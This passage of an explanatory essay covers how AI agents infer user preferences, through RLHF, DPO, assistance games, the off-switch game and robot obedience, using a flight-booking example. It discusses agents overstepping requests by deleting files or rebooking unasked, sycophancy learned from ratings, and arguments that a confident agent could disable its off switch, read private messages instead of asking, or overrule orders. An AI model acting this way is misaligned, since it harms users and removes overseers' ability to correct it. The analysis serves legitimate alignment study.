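This estimate can give agents too much credit for asking. A vague question counts as much as a precise one, although Li and colleagues found that vague questions often fail to recover the missing information. A question also counts if the agent carries on without waiting for a reply, so an agent that asked Dana about her meeting and bought the €74 ticket a second later would get the same credit as one that waited. An agent that only stated its assumption would get no credit for asking, even if Dana had plenty of time to correct it. The estimate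 is therefore most useful as a measure of what asking could achieve if users always answered fully and agents always waited.

### Reading too little or too much into a request

An agent reads a request too literally when it ignores a purpose of the user's that it could have recognised. It reads too much into the request when it acts on a purpose she doesn't have, or one she has but didn't intend it to pursue.

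Both mistakes correspond to misuses of Bayes' rule. An agent that reads Dana too literally considers only the likelihoods, which are 0.9 for "whatever the time" and 0.5 for the other reading. An agent that reads purposes into her request may put too much weight on its prior and too little on what she wrote, or it may treat the probability that she wants something as the probability that she was asking for it.

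Someone reviewing a transcript of the agent's work could look for these signs:

| Where to look | Too literal | A purpose read in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent consults | It opens the calendar, sees the meeting and never mentions it again | It opens her private messages, which it doesn't need for a booking |
| The reasons it gives | Dana asked for the cheapest flight | Dana would probably also like some time with her brother |
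| What it does | It buys the €74 seat without checking the arrival time against the meeting | It changes her return from Friday night to Sunday |
| What it reports | "Your flight is booked", with no mention of the clash | "I've also given you the weekend in Lisbon" |
| How Dana replies | "But that gets me there after the meeting" | "I didn't ask you to do that" |

The reviewer also has to know what information the agent had. If it couldn't see the calendar and Dana had never mentioned the meeting, it had no particular reason to think the €74 seat was wrong. The agent might still have been careless not to tell her the flight landed at 9 pm.

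The result alone may not show which mistake an agent made. In an example from OpenAI, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant might have taken "clean" to mean "empty", or it might have guessed that the user wanted a fresh start. Its reasoning and the files it opened beforehand could help show which happened. The developer needs to know which it was, because training the assistant to think harder about what users really want might correct the first problem but would probably make the second worse.

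Complaints also reveal excessive literalness more reliably than they reveal overreach. Dana will notice if she misses her meeting, but if the agent changes her return without any reason to think she wants that, she might be delighted to have the weekend in Lisbon. On the preference-based account, the agent has still made a mistake. A developer who counts only complaints would never find out about such changes.

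## Learning preferences from choices and ratings

Besides collecting complaints, developers pay people to compare a model's outputs, let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and record what people click on. To train an agent on any of this feedback, they have to infer people's preferences from their choices, which requires assumptions that the choices alone can't confirm.

### From comparisons to scores

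The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define, so they asked people which of two clips looked better. The method has four steps:

1. The model makes many attempts at a task.
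2. A person looks at two attempts and picks the better one. In the 2017 experiments, these were clips of one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair.
3. The developers fit a **reward model**, a second model that gives each attempt a score, so that the scores predict people's picks.
4. They train the first model by trial and error to make attempts that score highly.

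The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Developers of language models use the same steps, except that people compare two answers to a request instead of two clips.

The third step relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. To fit the scores, the developers add up a penalty for each comparison, −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice, and adjust the model to make the total as small as possible. If people pick A on 60% of occasions, the penalty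 is smallest when the predicted probability is also 0.6, so

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score can't show whether an output was good. If Dana compares two bookings that both miss her meeting, one still gets the higher score. The data can also hide gaps in people's rankings. When a rater said two clips were equally good, Christiano and colleagues counted half a vote for each, but when she said she couldn't compare them, they left the pair out.

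Some developers do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model on the comparisons themselves, and changes in its own probabilities take the place of scores:

implied lead of A = β × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))].

Here π(A) is the probability the model now gives answer A, π₀(A) is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a number the developers choose. If β is 0.3 and the model has become twice as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the implied lead is 0.3 × (ln 2 − ln ½) ≈ 0.42, which corresponds to raters picking A about 60% of the time. DPO uses the same formula to connect leads with choices, so it makes the same assumptions about the people choosing.

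### What a rating expresses

Suppose Dana gives her agent a thumbs up for booking the €74 seat. The developer receives the same data whether she approved of what the agent did because it told her the arrival time before it paid, was just pleased to have a cheap ticket, or tapped the icon to make it go away.

A preference-based agent needs to know the first attitude, while the second is more useful to a desire-based agent. The third is weak evidence of what Dana wants. A developer can partly separate the three by changing the question and its timing. The developer can ask about the agent's conduct with "Should it do the same next time?" Asking before the trip keeps luck from affecting the answer, and asking again a week later would show whether the first answer was an impulse.

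Paid raters often apply a standard instead of saying what they want themselves. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task before asking them to compare clips. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that a comparison also leaves out the rater's reasons, how strongly she holds her view, and whether she is speaking for herself or for the public good.

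### How frequency can hide strength

Without information about preference strength, a reward model can score the worse option higher. Suppose Dana's agent can either book at once (A) or ask her first (B), and she later always picks the option that was better on that occasion. On 60% of occasions, booking at once saves her a small interruption, a benefit of 1. On the other 40%, it leads to an important mistake, a loss of 5.

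If the reward model can't tell the two kinds of occasion apart, it gives A a lead of 0.41. But the average value of A, compared with asking first, is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

An agent trained on these scores would book at once every time, and Dana would be worse off.

This happens because the formula infers how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently they choose it. It assumes that people often pick the wrong option when the difference is small and rarely do so when it is large. If Dana chose this way, she would pick A 73% of the time when it was better by 1, and almost never when it was worse by 5. She would then pick A only 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 44% of the time overall, and the reward model would correctly rank B higher. The model gets the ranking wrong because Dana chooses more reliably than it assumes.

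More information about the situation would help. If the more serious mistakes all involve flights over €300, for example, a reward model that is given the price can learn to favour asking Dana about those flights. It still can't learn that one kind of mistake matters five times as much as the other, because Dana is completely consistent about both. To find that out, the developer has to ask her or see what she would give up to avoid each.

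### Any preference can fit the same behaviour

It might seem that the agent could work out Dana's mistakes by watching her for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that it can't do this from her behaviour alone. They describe a person with two components. Her reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation. Her planner p turns that reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she does in each situation, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

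p(R) = π.

Suppose Dana always books the cheapest flight. At least three pairs fit:

- She wants cheap flights and is good at getting what she wants.
- She hates cheap flights and reliably does the opposite of what would satisfy her.
- She wants nothing in particular and books cheap flights out of habit.

All three predict the same bookings in every situation, so more observation can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either, because whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits Dana's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

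Simplicity gives the agent little reason to reject the second and third explanations, however silly they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any program that describes Dana's planner and reward function can also compute her behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into a "habit", so the habit explanation is never much longer than the shortest explanation available. Adding two minus signs turns "wants cheap flights and chooses well" into "hates cheap flights and chooses badly".

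A realistic account of Dana is probably longer than either, because it would have to quantify her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for wine compared with chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer but don't prove it, and their results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language. Their proof that any reward function can fit doesn't depend on the conjecture or on that assumption.

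They conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share some of these, because we constantly judge what others want and often agree. Dana can't remove the need for them by telling the agent that she likes cheap flights, because her statement is also behaviour that the agent has to interpret. It is good evidence only if the agent assumes that people usually tell the truth about such things. That assumption is sensible, but the agent can't learn it from her bookings.

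### Assuming how people make mistakes

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually pick the better option and do so more reliably when the difference is large. The reward model's formula is based on this assumption. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. If raters pick A 90% of the time, the plain formula gives A a lead in reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With random answers included, 0.9 × P + 0.05 = 0.9, where P is the probability that a rater picks A when not answering at random. P is then about 0.94, and the lead rises to about 2.8.

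Random mistakes tend to average out over many choices, but biases don't. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore modelled particular biases, including short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with a person's preferences.

Suppose Dana keeps booking 7 am flights weeks ahead and then pays €60 the night before to switch to noon. A model that allows only random mistakes will estimate that she is nearly indifferent between the two. A model that includes a bias towards the present could infer that she really wants the early flight but is tempted to stay in bed. But she might also be right to switch, because by then she knows how tired she is. A desire-based agent might make the early flight harder to change if it attributed the switch to bias, or book noon in the first place if it thought she was right to switch.

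Another approach, in a 2019 paper that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. This needs fewer assumptions about particular biases, but it still assumes that people start out fairly close to rational, which rules out the possibility that Dana hates cheap flights and always buys them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows for methods like this because it shows only that an agent needs some assumptions, and people's agreement in their judgments of each other suggests that a few modest ones may help a lot.

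### Is a comparison a revealed preference?

Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a *revealed preference*. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that RLHF and DPO rest on revealed preference theory, and that AI researchers have mostly adopted it without considering alternatives. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

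These figures probably exaggerate how common the approach is. Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations to four influential ones, including Christiano and colleagues' paper and the one that introduced InstructGPT. Researchers who cite those papers are more likely than others to work with preference data. The annotators also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

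The criticism is also more convincing for some data than for others. A shopper who picks an apple gets the apple, but a contractor who compares two answers to a stranger's question doesn't have to use either one. She is giving an opinion because she was asked, so her choice is closer to a stated judgment than to a purchase. RLHF does take from economics the idea that a single score explains all the choices and that the model should maximize that score.

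Clicks and viewing time are much closer to the shopper's case, because people choose for themselves and often without much thought. Li (2026) adds in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people may act against their values because circumstances limit them or because they are trading one value against another. If Dana always flies with a budget airline, we can't tell from her bookings whether she likes its service or can't afford anything better.

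### When people click on things they don't want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) introduce a mathematical model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who might eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that nobody refills it. A host who judged by the nearly empty bowl would bring more chips, even if he only wanted to make the guest happy. Kleinberg and his colleagues assume that the platform is equally well-meaning, so advertising and profit don't cause the problem in their model.

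They divide the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2", and count only what system 2 gets out of the visit as the user's real benefit. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item while system 2 is still interested;
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing;
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 remains interested;
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that she goes on to the next one regardless.

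For the first part of the visit, she is getting something worthwhile. After that, she stays only because system 1 keeps her there. The expected benefit and number of items are

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p),

items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 decides not to visit at all. Setting v at 2 and W at 1 gives these results:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
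| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her considered interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Past her limit | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees nine items in both the second and third rows, although the user benefits nine times as much from the second. If it keeps increasing p because visits are getting longer, visits become longest just as her benefit reaches zero, and one more small increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the most active users are often the ones who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

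Engagement isn't always misleading in the model. Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, in which case visits and benefit rise together at first and then diverge. The model contains no field data, so we can't use it to estimate how often engagement tracks benefit on real platforms. It also assumes that system 2's wishes are the real ones, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but someone who regrets an evening of silly videos may have needed the rest.

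### A comparison with what Twitter users said

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a similar gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. That question is about the feed's conduct, so the answers are close to what a preference-based system should follow.

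The table compares the engagement-based feed with the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Users wanted such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Users wanted such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
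| Readers' view of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |

Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. What kept people on the site therefore differed from what they said they wanted for political tweets, and agreed with it only slightly for tweets in general. All these differences are modest, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

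The survey answers are also imperfect evidence of what people want. Someone who says yes or no to twenty tweets in a row may get tired, and a quick answer isn't necessarily a considered wish. The study measured reactions at only one time, so it doesn't show whether people would come to like a different feed.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-based feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side. A system that does what people say they want may therefore please them without making them better informed or kinder to their opponents.

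Some designers combine both kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues describe one method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with, and predicts, users' stated wishes. Another method uses when people return to a platform as evidence. That makes sense in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where system 2 decides whether to visit but often can't control when the user leaves. Dana's agent could similarly give more weight to what she asks for again next month than to what she accepts at midnight.

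### Flattery

Sycophancy can earn a chatbot good ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before this update reached real users, Williams and colleagues had already seen models learn to please simulated users in harmful ways.

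The tests before release didn't stop it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had asked testers to concentrate on tone and style and hadn't explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. Some still thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of people. These tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to make people like its answers will probably do well in them too.

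Ratings can still be useful. OpenAI still regards a thumbs down as a sign that something has gone wrong, and its older mix of signals had limited the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. That is true, but it is a separate problem, because Dana's ratings could teach a model to flatter her even if she were its only user.

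Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how such flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, and in one of them people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who used a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

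If Dana asked a model like this about her brother, its answer could make a reconciliation less likely and still get an excellent rating. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not how many relationships suffered. But they show that a highly rated answer can lead to a worse result by the user's own standards, at least if she wants to reconcile.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites a 2025 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate. A person who wants both warmth and accuracy may notice the warmth in every answer but the errors only occasionally, so her ratings would give warmth more weight than she would on reflection.

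### What people ask for in their own words

People comparing two answers can choose one but can't ask for a third. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, by Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale, therefore examines how 1,500 people from 75 countries described the behaviour they wanted from a language model. About 49% asked for truthfulness. Fewer than a quarter asked for any other value, including 23% who wanted a model that was helpful in a friendly or caring way, and 22% each for usefulness and politeness.

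People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by sources or expert consensus, others wanted all sides of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought models were suppressing. People disagreed more about whether models should sound human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% were in favour and 33% against. If developers pool comparisons from both groups to train one reward model, it will tend to favour the larger group's preference, much as the more frequent option won in Dana's case.

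About 18% of respondents opposed a model that tries to influence its users. Some worried about bias, and others wanted the model to leave decisions to people. These preferences about conduct would count against an agent that steers its user towards whatever satisfies her desires. Only 5% asked for obedience, although others may have taken it for granted. The survey covered how a language model should behave, so it can't show how much interference people would accept from an autonomous agent in return for better results.

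Coelho and Hale also checked 50 conversations from the same dataset. Nine of the twelve responses that made factual claims contained at least one error, and in two cases a user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to say how often this happens, but they illustrate another problem with inferring wants from choices. Someone who cares a great deal about the truth can still choose a false answer if she doesn't know it's false.

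Coelho and Hale say that respondents often distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. One said that a model should "never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Coelho and Hale don't count how many people made this distinction, and the survey may have encouraged it by asking people to describe any changes they wanted in different contexts. The answers were short, came from English-speaking crowdworkers and needed some interpretation, and two annotators agreed only moderately on which values they expressed.

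A single comparison can't record this kind of rule. Suppose one rater thinks a model should never use abusive language, and another thinks it may if the user asks. If the user hasn't asked for abuse, both raters will pick the polite answer. Their choices will differ only if the developers include a prompt that requests it, perhaps for a scene in a novel.

Coelho and Hale conclude that binary comparisons cannot capture these distinctions. This seems too strong when there are many comparisons, since a reward model that takes the user's request as input can learn to score the same language differently depending on whether she asked for it. But the developers would need enough examples of each exception and a record of which raters wanted it. It would be much easier to let Dana write "Don't read my messages unless I ask you to."

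## Deciding when to obey, ask or act on an inferred desire

A rule such as "Don't read my messages unless I ask you to" settles some choices in advance. For most others, Dana's agent has only her latest instruction and a guess about what she wants, so it can obey the instruction, ask her or act on the guess. The usual mathematical model of this problem is the **assistance game**, in which an agent serves a person's objective without being certain what it is.

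### How an assistance game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version. It has two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" covers any AI agent, and these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for each player;
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
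- θ, which describes what the human wants;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward for a turn, given the state and both players' actions;
- P₀, the starting probability of each state and each θ;
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

θ is chosen at random and revealed to the human but not to the robot. On every turn, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the designer doesn't directly reward teaching or learning. The robot can share the human's reward without sharing her tastes. If it works out that Dana wants coffee, it should bring her some rather than want coffee itself.

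One of the paper's examples shows why teaching can be worthwhile. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she makes two paperclips because she slightly prefers them, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is worth 92 × 0.52 ≈ 47.8. If she makes one of each to show that she values them almost equally, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is worth 51.

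What a robot should learn from a person's action depends on how she generally acts, because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, this determines how likely each action was under each goal. The model also assumes that the human and the robot both know the robot's starting beliefs, so the human can work out what it currently believes. Dana can't work out what her agent believes, and she doesn't consider what it will infer when she chooses flights.

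An assistance game can represent preferences about how the robot acts, because the reward can depend on the robot's actions as well as on the state of the world. In most examples, though, the reward depends only on results, in keeping with Russell's proposal that machines should aim to realise human preferences.

### The value of letting the user decide

Suppose an agent is considering an action worth U to its user, where doing nothing is worth 0 and the agent doesn't know U. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave it three choices:

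1. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth E[U], the average of U over the agent's beliefs.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational user allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives her U or 0, whichever is larger, and

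E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This holds because the larger of two numbers is never less than either of them, so its average can't be lower than either average. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. Its advantage over the next best choice is the smaller of two amounts:

advantage = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}.

The first amount is the benefit the user would lose if the agent never acted on an inferred desire, and the second is the harm she would suffer if it always did.

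The result holds only if the user's decisions depend on what is good for her. An agent has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, which strikes whether or not the agent is being useful. Similarly, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

The decision also depends on the agent's own beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these beliefs as a subjective probability distribution, and the game does not guarantee that the probabilities are accurate.

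### Should the agent rebook Dana's flight?

Suppose Dana has a seat on Friday's flight, and her agent could move her to Thursday so that she can see her brother. The change is worth +10 if she wants this and −20 if she doesn't. If the agent puts the probability that she wants it at 0.6, rebooking without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

The agent could instead propose the change. Let e be the chance that Dana judges the proposal wrongly, perhaps because she is in a hurry and misreads the date. If she wants the change, she approves it with probability 1 − e. If she doesn't, she approves it by mistake with probability e. Proposing is then worth

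0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

The same calculation with a probability of 0.9 gives quite different results:

| | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebook without asking | −2 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the change | 6 − 14e | 9 − 11e |
| Proposing is best while e is below | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| The same, if asking costs Dana 1 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Dana probably knows whether she wants an extra day with her brother, so e should be small, and even a purely desire-based agent should usually ask. Acting without asking is easier to justify on small matters, where interrupting her would be worse than making a mistake, or on technical matters that she would find hard to judge.

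The agent's overconfidence is a bigger worry. If it believes the probability is 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.6, it expects rebooking to gain 7, but the true expected value is −2. It is also less likely to ask the user, even though asking would have revealed the mistake.

Using one value of e for every proposal is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues instead treat the user as noisily rational, so that she allows an action with probability

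1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where this e is the mathematical constant and a larger β means a more erratic user. If β is 10, Dana wrongly refuses a change worth +10 about 27% of the time and wrongly accepts one worth −20 about 12% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, proposing is then worth about 6.3, so the agent rebooks without asking. If β is 5, proposing is worth about 7.9 and the agent asks.

They also derived a formula for an agent whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

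advantage of waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how fast the probability that the user allows the action rises with U, and a correction is a decision by the user that overrules the agent's best guess. If her decisions reflect her interests, uncertainty gives the agent more reason to wait for them. The agent has less reason to wait when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad for her.

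An agent designed to be so uncertain that it always asks will also propose worse actions, because it ignores good evidence about Dana. In the paper's simulations, users got the most value when the agent was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions available to the agent.

Dana might also reason perfectly but lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an agent always has an incentive to defer if the human knows everything it knows, and no incentive if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, telling the human more, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less. A developer therefore can't assume that giving Dana more information will make her agent defer to her more.

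### When the user has already given an order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order from a person on every turn and decides whether to follow it. Her orders are usually good but sometimes mistaken. The robot knows which features of an action might matter to her, such as price and travel time, but has to estimate from her past orders how much weight she gives each one.

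They measured two things. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order. The *autonomy advantage* is the expected extra reward from what the robot does, compared with following the order:

Δ = E[R(what the robot does) − R(what the person ordered)].

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model, choosing the best action given everything it has learned, can be expected to do at least as well as one that always obeys. It can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. Suppose Dana has ordered an aisle seat on fifty flights and then clicks "window" while running for a train. Her agent can reasonably suspect a slip. The paper also proves that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it eventually follows only the orders that were best for that person.

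In their simulations, the person chose among ten actions with ten features. The robot used maximum likelihood to estimate how she weighted the features, picking the weights that made her past orders most probable. It earned more than a blindly obedient robot, and it obeyed less as it learned more. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's independence, but only after a longer wait, because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

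These results assume that the robot's model of the person is right. The researchers then tried three ways of getting it wrong:

- **The wrong error rate.** This made no difference to the maximum-likelihood robot's choices, though it can change those of the theoretically best robot.
- **Irrelevant extra features.** The robot was more obedient than with the right model and still did better than blind obedience.
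- **Missing features.** The robot was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes the person would have been better off with one that simply obeyed.

Missing features are dangerous because they make sensible orders look like mistakes. Suppose Dana can choose between a three-hour flight for €100, a four-hour flight for €150 and a five-hour flight for €200. She orders the four-hour flight because only that one has the step-free boarding she needs. If the agent's model includes only price and time, no weighting of the two makes her flight the single best choice, so the agent concludes that she has made a mistake.

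Milli and her colleagues found a way to detect this. A maximum-likelihood robot with an adequate model should nearly always agree with the first order it sees. Their robot therefore obeyed ten orders as a trial and checked, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would recommend following it. If the estimates often disagreed with the orders, the robot kept obeying. This protected people when the model was missing features and did little harm otherwise. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

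An argument for desire-based agents that relies on the theorem overlooks that a person may mind being overruled. In the model, the reward depends on what the robot does, not on whether the person ordered it. Overruling her therefore does her no harm in itself, so the model doesn't show how an agent should treat someone who minds.

### Does an agent stop deferring once it has learned enough?

If an agent lets Dana decide because it is uncertain, it may stop deferring to her once it knows enough. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this as an objection to assistance games and called it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that is supposed to optimise people's preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips. The AI is unsure only about which colour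 people like best and doesn't doubt the plan to make paperclips, which is its actual mistake.

The argument has four steps:

1. The agent defers because the user's decisions tell it something about what she wants.
2. It can also learn what she wants in other ways, such as by watching her.
3. Once it has learned all it can, her decisions tell it nothing new, and it has no reason to wait for them.
4. If it foresees this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it expects to do better by staying on, learning more and then acting.

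Dana's case shows that the problem can arise without a superintelligent machine. At a probability of 0.6 and an error rate of 0.1, proposing the change is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6. Suppose her private messages would reveal for certain whether she wants to see her brother. The agent could read them and rebook only if she does, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it would prefer reading her messages to asking her. The off-switch paper acknowledges that its model treats the human's decision as the only source of information, and that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide.

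Some defenders of assistance games accept the conclusion but don't think it is a problem. They argue that if the agent really knows what Dana wants, overruling it could only give her less of what she wants. For them, the danger is an agent that wrongly thinks it knows, which can happen if its starting beliefs rule out the truth. An agent that assigns zero probability to Dana wanting to avoid her brother will attribute every refusal to embarrassment. Defenders say bad starting assumptions like this are a problem for nearly every approach to alignment.

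Critics reply that people want an off switch precisely because their assumptions might be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, which supports the critics because it means some errors could remain after any amount of observation. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* argues that the formula an agent uses to learn from its programmers may be wrong in a way that the agent's uncertainty doesn't cover. The programmers therefore need to be able to correct what the agent does. If it only treats their objections as data, it could use its formula to learn what it can from them and then ignore the programmers.

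Another reply is that real agents are nowhere near complete knowledge, especially since people change. Dana's agent doesn't have complete knowledge either, but it already prefers to act without asking at a probability of 0.9 and an error rate of 0.2. Research on changing preferences also leaves out some of the hardest cases. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences differ from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant can't influence them.

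Assistance games may still be useful as a stopgap while agents know much less about people than people do about themselves, because an agent that asks for the wrong theoretical reason is better than one that doesn't ask. But developers who rely on assistance games need another safeguard for when the agent becomes confident about what people want.

### Authority as a payoff or a constraint

So far, Dana has cared only about ending up on the right flight. Suppose she also dislikes the agent changing her booking without asking, which lowers the value of acting alone by 5. At a probability of 0.9, acting alone is now worth 7 − 5 = 2. Proposing is still worth 9 − 11e if asking doesn't bother her, so it is better when e is below 0.64, up from 0.18.

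This partly answers the objection about full information. Even if the agent is certain that Dana wants to travel on Thursday, acting alone is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and proposing is worth 10 × (1 − e), so it should ask unless she gets such decisions wrong at least half the time. The agent also knows that she wants to be asked, and learning more about her doesn't change that.

Treating authority as a payoff lets it matter more in some decisions than in others. Dana may hardly care who picks her seat but care a lot about who contacts her family. It also explains why an agent should sometimes act without permission in an emergency. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that deference could include leaving decisions to people even when the AI thinks it knows better, but also warns against too much deference. If a system running a city's electrical grid let a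 single person shut it down, many people could suffer or die.

However, if Dana's objection to the agent acting alone counts only as a payoff, the agent is most willing to overrule her when the stakes are highest. If we multiply the value of the trip by ten, to +100 and −200, and she still minds by 5, acting alone at 0.9 is worth 65 and proposing is worth 90 − 110e. Proposing is now better only if e is below 0.23.

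The payoff also depends on numbers the agent has to estimate. If it estimates how much she minds at 1 instead of 5, the original threshold drops from 0.64 to 0.27. The agent infers both what she wants and how much she minds from the same behaviour, so it could easily get both wrong together.

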